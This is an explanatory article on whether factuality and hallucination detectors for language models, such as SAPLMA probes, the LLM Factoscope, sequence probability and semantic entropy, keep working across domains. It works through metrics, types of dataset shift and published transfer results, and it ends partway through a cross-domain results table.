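# Do factuality detectors for language models transfer between domains, and how should their training data be chosen?

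## What is a factuality detector, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A factuality detector is a classifier or score that predicts whether a language model's answer is factually correct. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so a system can use a detector to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. Some detectors use only the model's output, such as the probability of an answer or how much the answers vary when the model answers the same question several times. Others are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations without changing the model.

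A probe learns from examples that come from a particular source, such as trivia questions or school mathematics. A detector transfers if it still separates right answers from wrong ones when they come from a different source. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with roughly 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The findings are less certain for the largest commercial systems.

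### One question inside the model

*LLM Factoscope* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used the prompt "The book Twilight was written by" to train a detector. The correct continuation is "Stephenie Meyer".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and the vector passes through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update for token $i$ at layer $l$, leaving aside some normalisation steps:

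$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

The vector $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In later layers, the hidden state at the word "by" can therefore carry information about the book and about the relation between a book and its author.

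The feed-forward network contains neurons, each of which has an activation value for each token. He and colleagues count 6,400 neurons per layer in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An activation map consists of the values of these neurons across all layers for one token. Reading neuron activations is different from reading hidden states. The hidden state is the running total that one layer passes to the next, while neuron activations are intermediate values in computing a single addition to that total.

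After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an unembedding matrix to get one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a name of several tokens takes several passes, each with its own probabilities. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to the hidden state of a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which token the model would have produced if it had stopped there. We treat the resulting probabilities as an output-side signal, although they come from inside the model.

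The token position a detector reads matters as much as the layer, so two probes that both use layer 16 can still work from quite different information. A detector that reads at "by" works before the model has generated any of the answer, while one that reads at the last token of "Meyer" can use the whole answer. Others average over every token of the answer.

### Building a probe

SAPLMA, short for Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations, is a simple, widely used probe. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) first compiled 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they filled sentence templates with values from tables and made false statements by using a value from another row. For example, they paired "The atomic number of Hydrogen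 is 1" with a false version that gave the number as 34. ChatGPT generated the scientific facts and their opposites, and two human annotators checked them.

Azaria and Mitchell then fed each statement to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b and stored the hidden state at its last token. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The researchers did not know which layer would hold the clearest signal, so they trained separate probes on layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They expected early layers to deal with low-level features of the text and the last layer to concentrate on the next token.

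Each probe is a feed-forward network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and a single output, which a sigmoid function squeezes between 0 and 1. That comes to about 1.1 million adjustable weights, against 6.7 billion in OPT. Training takes five passes over the data. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, who use SAPLMA as a component of their own method, write the training objective as a cross-entropy loss:

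$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is correct, $p_i$ is the probe's output for that answer, and training adjusts the weights $W$ to make the loss small. (Azaria and Mitchell's probe instead outputs the probability that a statement is true.) For a wrong answer, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

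Azaria and Mitchell trained on ready-made sentences. To build a detector for a model's own answers, researchers ask the model questions, label each answer, store the hidden states and fit the network in the same way. Deng and colleagues label an answer by whether it agrees in meaning with a reference answer. For long texts, *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) splits the text into single claims and checks each one by retrieval from Wikipedia or by web search. One version of its probe is a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. In all these procedures the label comes from some checker, so a probe can learn the checker's biases along with the facts. A probe is also tied to the model that supplied its training vectors, because the 1,000th number in one model's hidden state may have no relation to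 the 1,000th number in another's.

### Scores that need no training

Maximum sequence probability (MSP) is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, define it for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens as a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

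The uncertainty score is one minus this product. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, its MSP is 0.85. MSP penalizes longer answers. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36, even though the model was as sure of each one as it was of the second token in the short answer. Word frequency also affects the score. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability several hundred thousand times smaller than it gave the shorter, false sentence "Humans don't need water". Some methods average the log-probabilities over the tokens to remove the direct penalty for length.

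Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the score, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers share a group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The score is the entropy over the groups $c$:

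$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

In the simplest version, $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of samples that fall in group $c$. Suppose seven of ten samples name Stephenie Meyer as the author of *Twilight*, two name Anne Rice and one names Suzanne Collins. The entropy is then 0.80 (with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

This version needs only the generated text, but it requires ten generations per question. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses popular misconceptions the model has learned, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time and the entropy is low. A probe could in principle catch such an error if its training labels cover similar errors.

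### AUROC and PRR

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five invented answers are enough to compute it by hand:

| Answer | Detector's suspicion | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | correct |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | correct |
| E | 0.1 | correct |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers with each of the three correct ones gives six pairs. Answer A ranks above B, D and E, so three pairs are in the right order. Answer C ranks above D and E but below B, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

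AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table fell by half, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but a system that flags answers scoring above 0.5 would flag none of them. A detector can therefore keep its AUROC in a new domain and still be useless at its old threshold.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) starts from a different use, in which the system discards the most suspect answers and keeps the rest. One plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share discarded and takes the area under that curve. Vashurin and colleagues then compare the area with those of a random ranking and of an oracle that discards the worst answers first:

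$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{detector} - AUC_{random}}{AUC_{oracle} - AUC_{random}}$$

A PRR of 1 means that the detector matches the oracle, 0 means that it matches random rejection, and a negative value means that it tends to discard the better answers. In the table above, the detector's accuracy is 0.60 with nothing discarded, then 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1 after discarding answers A to D in turn. The oracle's accuracy is 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points, and random rejection stays at 0.60 on average. Using the mean of each curve's five points as its area gives a PRR of 0.75.

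PRR depends on how much of the rejection curve is included. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes it over only the first 50% of rejections, on the ground that discarding more would be impractical for most applications. With that cutoff, the same five answers give a PRR of 0.39. PRR values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same cutoff, and a PRR of 0.4 is not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.4, which would be worse than guessing.

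PRR does have one advantage for summaries and translations, where quality comes in degrees. Unlike AUROC, it doesn't need a cut-off between correct and incorrect outputs. Vashurin and colleagues complain that researchers have chosen this cut-off quite arbitrarily.

### What changes in a new domain

Suppose a probe is trained on short questions about who wrote which book. New data may differ in subject, such as chemical elements, or in task, such as summarising news articles instead of answering questions. The answer format may change from a name to a letter in a multiple-choice test. The questions may be harder, so that the model gets 40% of them wrong instead of 10%. Finally, the internal pattern that accompanied wrong answers about books may accompany correct answers in the new data.

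Real datasets tend to differ in several of these ways at once. In the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, the reference answers average 4.3 tokens in TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 128.6 tokens in GSM8k (school mathematics problems). If a detector trained on TriviaQA does worse on GSM8k, we can't tell from the drop alone whether the mathematics or the length caused it. The six topics in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset come much closer to differing only in subject, since most of the sentences follow fixed patterns and about half are true. The share of wrong answers depends on the model and the prompt as well as the questions. For example, Farquhar and colleagues left out the source passages that accompany some of their question sets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

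Statisticians classify such changes by how the joint distribution of the features $x$ and the label $y$ changes. For a factuality detector, $x$ is the detector's input and $y$ is whether the answer is correct. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines each type of change by the factor of the distribution that changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the features, $p(x)$, changes, while their relation to the label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then must do so in cartoons. A probe trained on books meets covariate shift if chemistry questions produce hidden states that were rare in its training data but relate to correctness in the same way. One remedy, importance weighting, gives more weight to the training examples that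 resemble the new domain.

In base-rate shift, also known as label shift or prior probability shift, the share of wrong answers $p(y)$ changes, but the characteristics of wrong answers and of correct answers stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 170 answers, and 47% of those are actually wrong. If 400 are wrong, it flags 380, and 84% of those are actually wrong. Its AUROC is the same in both cases, because AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random correct one, regardless of how many there are of each. The threshold may still need to change.

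Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose a detector reads the length of the answer. Long answers might be mostly wrong on trivia, because the model pads when it lacks the fact, and mostly right on mathematics, because the model has written out its working. A detector that learned on trivia to rate long answers as likely wrong would then score below 0.5 on mathematics. In a milder case, answers with an MSP of 0.6 might be right 60% of the time in one domain and 30% in another, though the ranking within each domain could stay the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any learning system, since nothing in the old data reveals the new relation, and concludes that the remedy has to involve further learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

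The type of shift depends on the detector's features as well as on the questions. Moving from trivia to chemistry doesn't change which trivia answers are correct. But a hidden state or a single probability compresses the question and answer, and the same value can go with different error rates in different subjects. Covariate shift in the text can therefore become concept shift for the detector.

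### Three test designs

The simplest test of transfer is to train a detector on one dataset and evaluate it on another. It is easy to run and interpret, but the result may depend heavily on which two datasets are used.

A leave-one-out test trains a detector on all datasets but one, evaluates it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA this way, training on five topics and testing on the sixth. The design suits developers who have labelled data from several sources and expect to use the detector on a new one. The test can be easier than it sounds, because the training data may include a dataset similar to the one left out. For example, a detector evaluated on one collection of news summaries may have been trained on another.

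A full transfer matrix has a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain, and each cell holds the detector's score for that pair. *ICR Probe* (2025) presents such results as heatmaps. Six datasets give 36 cells, of which the six on the diagonal are in-distribution and the other 30 measure transfer. The fair comparison is between the diagonal cell and the others in its column, because they share the same test questions and differ only in training data. Cells in the same row have different test sets, some of which are harder than others. An untrained score such as MSP has no training domain, so it has one value per column, which is the natural baseline for a trained probe to beat.

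Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, combine these ideas into a ladder of five settings. The detector trains on data from the test source itself, a leave-one-out mixture, a single dataset from the same task, several datasets from a different task, or a single dataset from a different task, with the amount of training data held constant. They built the ladder because earlier results were hard to compare. Among the papers they surveyed, no two used the same combination of out-of-distribution datasets, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 46% left out a strong untrained baseline.

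## Where does the advice to match training and test data come from?

The LLM Factoscope paper, which He and colleagues first posted in December 2023, gives an early and explicit version of the advice. They trained their detector, the Factoscope, on questions about many subjects and found that it was less accurate on kinds of question missing from its training data. Their explanation was that a model's neurons respond differently to different subjects, and that signals from the model's output distribution depend less on the subject than neuron activations do. They concluded that someone building a historical assistant should train its detector on historical data.

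Both claims rest on a test of six open-weight models with three held-out question types, and the test supports them less than it first seems to.

### Four measurements at one token

The Factoscope, developed by He and colleagues, is based on the lie detector, which records a person's physiological responses. The Factoscope records four quantities inside the language model. For the earlier prompt, "The book Twilight was written by", it records them when the model has read "by" and is about to produce the first piece of a name.

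One input is the activation map, which holds 307,200 values for this one token across the 48 layers of GPT2-XL. The second input lists how the token that the model finally chooses ranks by probability at each layer, among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The remaining inputs are the k most probable tokens at each layer (the top-k tokens) and their probabilities.

To get ranks and probabilities for the earlier layers, the Factoscope relies on the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's final scores, or logits, in terms of the hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

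$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\,W_U$$

Here $F_{\ell'}$ is the addition made by layer $\ell'$, LayerNorm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

*LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of what model internals reveal about answer correctness, gives the same formula without the normalisation step.

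Suppose the lens puts the chosen token at rank 900 in layer 12, rank 40 in layer 24, rank 3 in layer 36 and rank 1 in layer 48. Raw ranks are awkward inputs for a neural network because they span such a wide range, so He and colleagues rescale them. Their printed formula contains an error, because its denominator is almost zero at rank 2, which would give the second-place token an enormous value. They evidently meant a score that equals 1 for the top token and shrinks towards 0 as the rank gets worse, as $1/r$ does for rank $r$. With $1/r$, the four ranks become 0.001, 0.025, 0.33 and 1. If the model always picks its most probable token, the last value is 1 for both right and wrong answers, so any information about correctness has to come from earlier layers.

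The lens itself is unreliable on some models. It works reasonably well for GPT-2, one of the Factoscope's six models, but Belrose and colleagues found that it worked poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the token the model had been given as input. The lens is also biased towards some words regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over many texts, once with the lens and once at the model's final layer, and measured the gap between the two averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 or 5 bits. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens understates a word's probability by a factor of 16 on a logarithmic average.

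Their repair, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which translate that layer's hidden state into the form the last layer expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible, which requires no true/false labels. The trained lens had much less bias than the older lens and predicted text better at every depth. The Factoscope's rank and probability inputs come from the older lens, so they include any distortion that lens has in the models concerned.

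### Do wrong answers take a different path through the layers?

The lens-based inputs can help only if the path to a wrong answer looks different from the path to a right one. He et al. report distinguishable patterns in the models' inner states for factual and non-factual content. Later measurements showed smaller differences.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models of roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters on 11 multiple-choice datasets. At each layer, they measured the probabilities of the answer letters and averaged the winning letter's probability separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The two averages stayed close across layers. Both jumped abruptly at about the same layers, and after the jump the average was somewhat lower for wrong answers.

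They also recorded the layer from which the final answer letter stayed the most probable. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Going by the table of results, the correlation between being wrong and settling late is positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset, and below 0.3 in 58 of them. Most of the visible difference between right and wrong answers is therefore in the final probability, which one can read from the last layer without a lens.

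*What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) compared factual and hallucinated outputs on a question dataset and on news summaries. One feature it used was the rank of the least confident token in an output. The average rank differed a great deal between factual and hallucinated outputs, but the distributions overlapped so much that the feature separated the two groups poorly.

None of this refutes the Factoscope. Kim and colleagues looked at averages over single-letter answers, whereas the Factoscope works on open completions, and a trained network can combine small differences that no single average shows. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Belrose and colleagues used the path of predictions across layers to detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, often with near-perfect accuracy. Still, it is not safe to assume that the three lens-based inputs contribute much to the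 Factoscope's accuracy just because it uses them.

### Sub-models, triplet loss and support set

The four inputs have different shapes, and the Factoscope uses a separate sub-model for each. ResNet18, a convolutional network originally built for images, suits inputs that form a grid, such as neurons by layers. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, which suits a series of ranks from the first layer to the last. For each answer, the Factoscope combines the sub-models' outputs into one vector, called an embedding.

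SAPLMA learns to output a probability. The Factoscope learns distances instead. It is a Siamese network, which means that the same network with the same weights embeds every example, and training compares the results. Each comparison uses three answers: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ with the same label as the anchor and a negative $n$ with the opposite label. In its standard form the triplet loss is

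$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a margin that the developer chooses. Suppose the anchor is a correct answer, another correct answer lies 0.4 away, a wrong answer lies 0.9 away and the margin is 1. The loss is 0.5. Training can reduce it by pulling the two correct answers together or by pushing the wrong one off, and the loss reaches zero once the wrong answer is at least 1 further away than the correct one.

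This objective might help with transfer. If the anchor is a correct answer about a book and the positive is a correct answer about an athlete, the loss pulls the two together even though their subjects differ. But it can do this only for subjects in the training data, and the formula doesn't control where answers about a new subject end up.

After training, the detector still needs labelled examples for reference, and He and colleagues use a support set of 100 samples that they did not use in training. The Factoscope embeds a new answer, finds the closest member of the support set and copies its label. A developer could therefore change the detector's behaviour by replacing the support set, without retraining the network.

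### The prompts and their labels

The dataset contains 247,246 prompts in seven categories: art, sport, literature, geography, history, science and economics. Each prompt gives one half of a relation, and the model should continue with the other half. Book-Author prompts give a book, and the model should name its author. Celebrity-Country and Athlete-Country prompts give a person, and the model should name a country.

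He et al. judge the continuation by its first word. This rule makes it easy to label thousands of answers, and it suits a detector that looks at a single token, but it inevitably mislabels some answers. If the correct author is John Steinbeck, a model that is about to write "John Grisham" is marked correct because the first word matches. "United" is likewise marked correct for both the United States and the United Kingdom. Such errors are likely to be more common for some relations than for others, so part of any drop in performance between relations may come from the labels rather than the detector.

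The number of prompts also overstates how much data each detector learned from. Each detector trains on one model's answers, and for StableLM, He and colleagues list only 3,445 training examples, about 1.4% of the number of prompts. The standard ResNet18 has around 11 million weights.

### Accuracy on familiar and held-out relations

On relations that were in the training data, the Factoscope classified 96.1% to 98.3% of answers correctly, depending on the language model. He and colleagues then ran a leave-one-out test, holding out Book-Author, Celebrity-Country and Athlete-Country in turn. They ran the same test on SAPLMA, a simpler probe, for comparison. The averages over the six models are as follows.

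| Detector | Familiar relations | Held-out relations | Loss in points | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoscope | 97.5% | 83.3% | 14.2 | 2.5% to 16.7% |
| SAPLMA | about 84% | about 75.0% | about 9 | 16% to 25% |

(The SAPLMA average for held-out relations would be 74.5% with the figures as printed. For Vicuna-7B, however, the printed average is 0.750, while the three results behind it average 0.783. The table uses the corrected value.)

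The Factoscope remains more accurate than SAPLMA on held-out relations, but its lead shrinks from about 13.5 points to about 8. Its error rate grows nearly sevenfold, while SAPLMA's grows by a factor of about 1.6. On these figures, a developer choosing between the two for an unfamiliar relation would pick the Factoscope. However, its 97.5% accuracy on familiar questions overstates its accuracy on new relations by much more than SAPLMA's does.

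The averages also obscure the Factoscope's failure to transfer to held-out relations with StableLM. The small training set is a plausible cause, since a large network can fit 3,445 examples closely without learning anything general. But He et al. did not vary the amount of data while holding the model fixed, so the cause could instead be something particular to StableLM. Either way, the average for the other five models is higher than 83.3%, and the choice of language model seems to matter as well as the choice of relation.

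Accuracy is a limited measure here because, unlike AUROC, it can fall when only the threshold is off. How good 83.3% is also depends on the share of wrong answers among the test examples. If half are wrong, it is far above guessing, but if 80% are wrong, a detector that flags every answer would score 80%.

A more serious uncertainty is whether the support set included answers from the held-out relation. He et al. state only that its 100 samples weren't used in training. Suppose Book-Author is held out and the support set includes some labelled Book-Author answers. A new answer about a book can then find a close neighbour from its own relation, so the network only has to place right and wrong answers about books apart from each other, no matter where. That would be adaptation with a few labelled examples. If the support set contains no answers about books, the network has to place correct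 answers about books near correct answers about films or cities, which is much harder and is what most people would understand by transfer.

SAPLMA has no support set, so it scored 75.0% without labelled examples from the new relation. The Factoscope scored 83.3%, but its support set may have included such examples, which could account for part of its 8-point lead. To find out, someone would need to repeat the test and state what the support set contains.

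### The explanation in terms of neurons

He and colleagues attribute the loss to the activation maps. Prompts about art activate different neurons from prompts about science, so a detector trained on one subject receives unfamiliar values when applied to another. They argue that the ranks and probabilities do not depend on the subject in this way.

The first half of this explanation is plausible, but it describes only covariate shift, which a detector can still work under. If some neurons respond to the subject and others to whether the model has recalled a fact, a probe trained on several subjects can learn to ignore the neurons that respond to the subject. To explain the drop in performance, one would have to show that the neurons that separate right from wrong answers about art fail to do so for science. A difference in average activations between the two subjects doesn't establish that.

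The comparison with SAPLMA is a rough check on the second half of the explanation. SAPLMA reads only internal activations, while the Factoscope also uses output-side signals. If the activations were the weak point and the output-side signals stayed reliable, SAPLMA should have lost more on held-out relations than the Factoscope, but it lost about 5 points less. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the Factoscope started from a higher score and its activation map gives it far more values to overfit than SAPLMA's single hidden state. The two detectors also differ in their networks, training objectives and classification methods, any of which could have produced the gap or made it smaller.

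He and colleagues' ablation, which compares versions of the Factoscope with different inputs, could have settled the matter if one version had used only output-side signals. Every version includes the activation maps, so the experiment can show that output-side signals add something to activations, but not how they would transfer on their own. He and colleagues did include an output-only baseline, Calibration-Prob, in the comparison on familiar relations. They left it out of the held-out test, where it should do comparatively well if the explanation is right.

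The three lens-based inputs may also depend on the subject of the question. The top-k tokens are the clearest case. They will tend to be pieces of names for a question about a book, and countries for a question about an athlete. A detector given these tokens could learn that some countries are right more often than others, which would help with athletes but not with books. The ranks and probabilities are less obviously tied to the subject, but the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured affects them too. If the lens favours certain words whatever the context, then the rank of "France" in a middle layer depends partly on the word itself, and not only on how far the model has got with the question.

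Kim and colleagues' results are a more direct test because they give the correlation between an answer being wrong and settling late for each dataset. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it is 0.484 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and −0.168 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. A detector that learned from SciQ to distrust answers that settle late would do slightly worse than chance on BoolQ. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation ranges from 0.480 on SciQ down to 0.010 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. These datasets differ in task as well as subject, so the figures don't isolate the effect of subject. They do show that a signal doesn't transfer just because it can be expressed in ranks or probabilities. Later studies that directly compare output-side signals with activations are a much better basis for a verdict than the Factoscope.

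### What the experiment supports

The held-out test removed a relation each time, which is a smaller change than removing a subject. The prompts kept the same short form, and the model still had to complete a sentence with a name or a country. Two of the three relations even share their answers. When Athlete-Country was held out, Celebrity-Country remained in the training data, and the detector could still learn from thousands of cases in which a model linked a person to a country. (For StableLM it would have been hundreds at most.)

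These are rough orders of magnitude, because they depend on how each model's examples divide among the relations. The overlap makes the two country tests easier than a test on a new subject would be, and a drop in performance on them is hard to attribute to the subject alone.

The advice combines two recommendations. The first is to include the domain in which the detector will work in the training data. The leave-one-out results support this, since accuracy fell when the relevant relation was missing. The second is to train on little besides that domain, which is how a developer would naturally read the example of the historical assistant. The results don't test this directly, because He and colleagues never trained a detector on history alone.

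Their results on familiar relations even give some reason to doubt it. The detectors that reached 96.1% to 98.3% were trained on a mixture of subjects. If art and science prompts in the training data hurt a detector's performance on history, the harm must have been small on average, because only about 2.5 points were left to gain. Specialising also leaves each detector with less training data. If StableLM's 3,445 examples were spread evenly over the seven categories, each detector would have fewer than 500.

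Users of a historical assistant will ask why a war began or how two treaties differ, and it will reply in paragraphs. The history prompts in the Factoscope's dataset instead call for a continuation that can be graded by its first word. A detector trained on them would match the assistant's subject but not its task, its answer length or, probably, its error rate. Testing the advice properly would require training one detector on history and another on the same number of examples from all seven categories, then comparing them on the same history questions. A third detector, trained on everything except history, would show how much of the benefit comes from including history and how much from excluding the other categories.

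## How much does a detector lose when the subject changes?

When tested on a new subject, detectors lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their advantage over guessing. The largest losses come from experiments that also changed the task and the answer format, so they probably overstate the effect of changing the subject alone.

### Six topics and one sentence pattern

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 leave-one-out test of SAPLMA came closer than most later work to changing only the subject. The table shows accuracy on each held-out topic at each model's best layer. Guessing would score about 50%.

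| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3% | 92.2% |
| Inventions | 72.7% | 89.4% |
| Chemical elements | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Animals | 60.6% | 77.7% |
| Companies | 81.2% | 86.6% |
| Scientific facts | 68.2% | 82.5% |
| Average | 71.0% | 83.0% |

Something clearly carries over to the new topic, and it is more than the wording, because the same kind of classifier scored only 54% when it read sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model. The figures are slightly too high, since the best layer was chosen using the test results.

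Azaria and Mitchell never tested a probe on new sentences from its own training topics, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to the change of topic. The nearest substitute is the probe's accuracy on its training sentences, which averaged 86.4% for OPT at layer 20, 15 points above the held-out average. Some of that gap comes from memorisation, since the network reached 62.5% on its training data even with randomly shuffled labels, so the loss from the new topic is probably smaller than 15 points.

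The low scores on elements and animals may not be failures of transfer either. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models' training data contained a lot about cities and companies, and less about chemical elements and the rarer animals. If a model hasn't learned the atomic number of scandium, no probe can recover it from the hidden state. Accuracy on inventions was 17 points higher with Llama 2 than with OPT, although the probe was trained on the same sentences, which fits this explanation.

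A further test replaced the template sentences with 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. At layer 28, a probe trained on all six topics had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 63.6%. SAPLMA labelled roughly 70% of the sentences true, when 48.6% were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, 0.88 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71.3%. Part of the lost accuracy was therefore due to a misplaced threshold, which about 70 labelled sentences were enough to correct.

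### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt SAPLMA for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and again found good accuracy on held-out topics. They then negated sentences about scientific facts and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun", for example, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

At layer 56, a probe trained without the scientific facts classified 82.1% of them correctly. Its accuracy on the negated facts was 37.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would give a sentence and its negation the same label, so it would get only about 18% of the negations right. The actual accuracy was between 18% and 50%, so the probe seems to have responded to the negation in some sentences but not in many others.

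The researchers next added the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to 56.8%, still barely above guessing. In the corresponding test on negated sentences about companies, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 62.9%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. The original dataset contains few negations, so training on it would not have discouraged the probes from learning such a feature.

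*Truth is Universal* describes a classifier meant to overcome this failure and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements. The failure may therefore come more from how these probes were built than from what the hidden states contain.

The probe did well on the original facts, but its score fell 45 points when "not" was added to them, even though the subject stayed the same. That drop is about three times the rough maximum of 15 points for a change of subject, although the two figures come from different language models.

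### A transfer matrix for single neurons

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports a much larger loss. Gao and colleagues had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons were enough to predict its errors on trivia questions. Vaddi and Vaddi followed that group's method to test whether such neurons also predict errors in other domains.

The method scores each neuron by the size of what it adds to the hidden state. For neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$, the score is

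$$\text{CETT}_j^{(\ell)} = a_j^{(\ell)} \cdot \lVert w_j^{(\ell)} \rVert_2$$

where $a_j^{(\ell)}$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that the neuron multiplies by this activation and adds to the hidden state. A neuron with activation 3 and a vector of length 0.2 scores 0.6. So does one with activation 0.5 and a vector of length 1.2.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 such neurons each, which makes about 459,000 scores per answer. (The paper gives 917,000, twice the product of these figures.) With at most 1,000 questions per domain, an ordinary classifier could fit the training data perfectly by chance. Vaddi and Vaddi therefore use logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the training loss. This sets most weights to exactly zero. For trivia, 71 neurons kept nonzero weights in Phi-3.5-mini and 131 in Nemotron-Mini-4B.

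Researchers trained one detector per domain on each of five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every detector on all six domains.

| Domain | Dataset | Task | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | trivia questions | free text |
| Legal | CaseHOLD | identify the holding of a case | one of five options |
| Financial | FinancialPhraseBank | judge the sentiment of a sentence | one of three labels |
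| Science | ARC-Challenge | school science questions | one of four options |
| Moral | ETHICS | judge whether an action is acceptable | one of two labels |
| Code | Devign | decide whether code is vulnerable | one of two labels |

The transfer matrix below gives the AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
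| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

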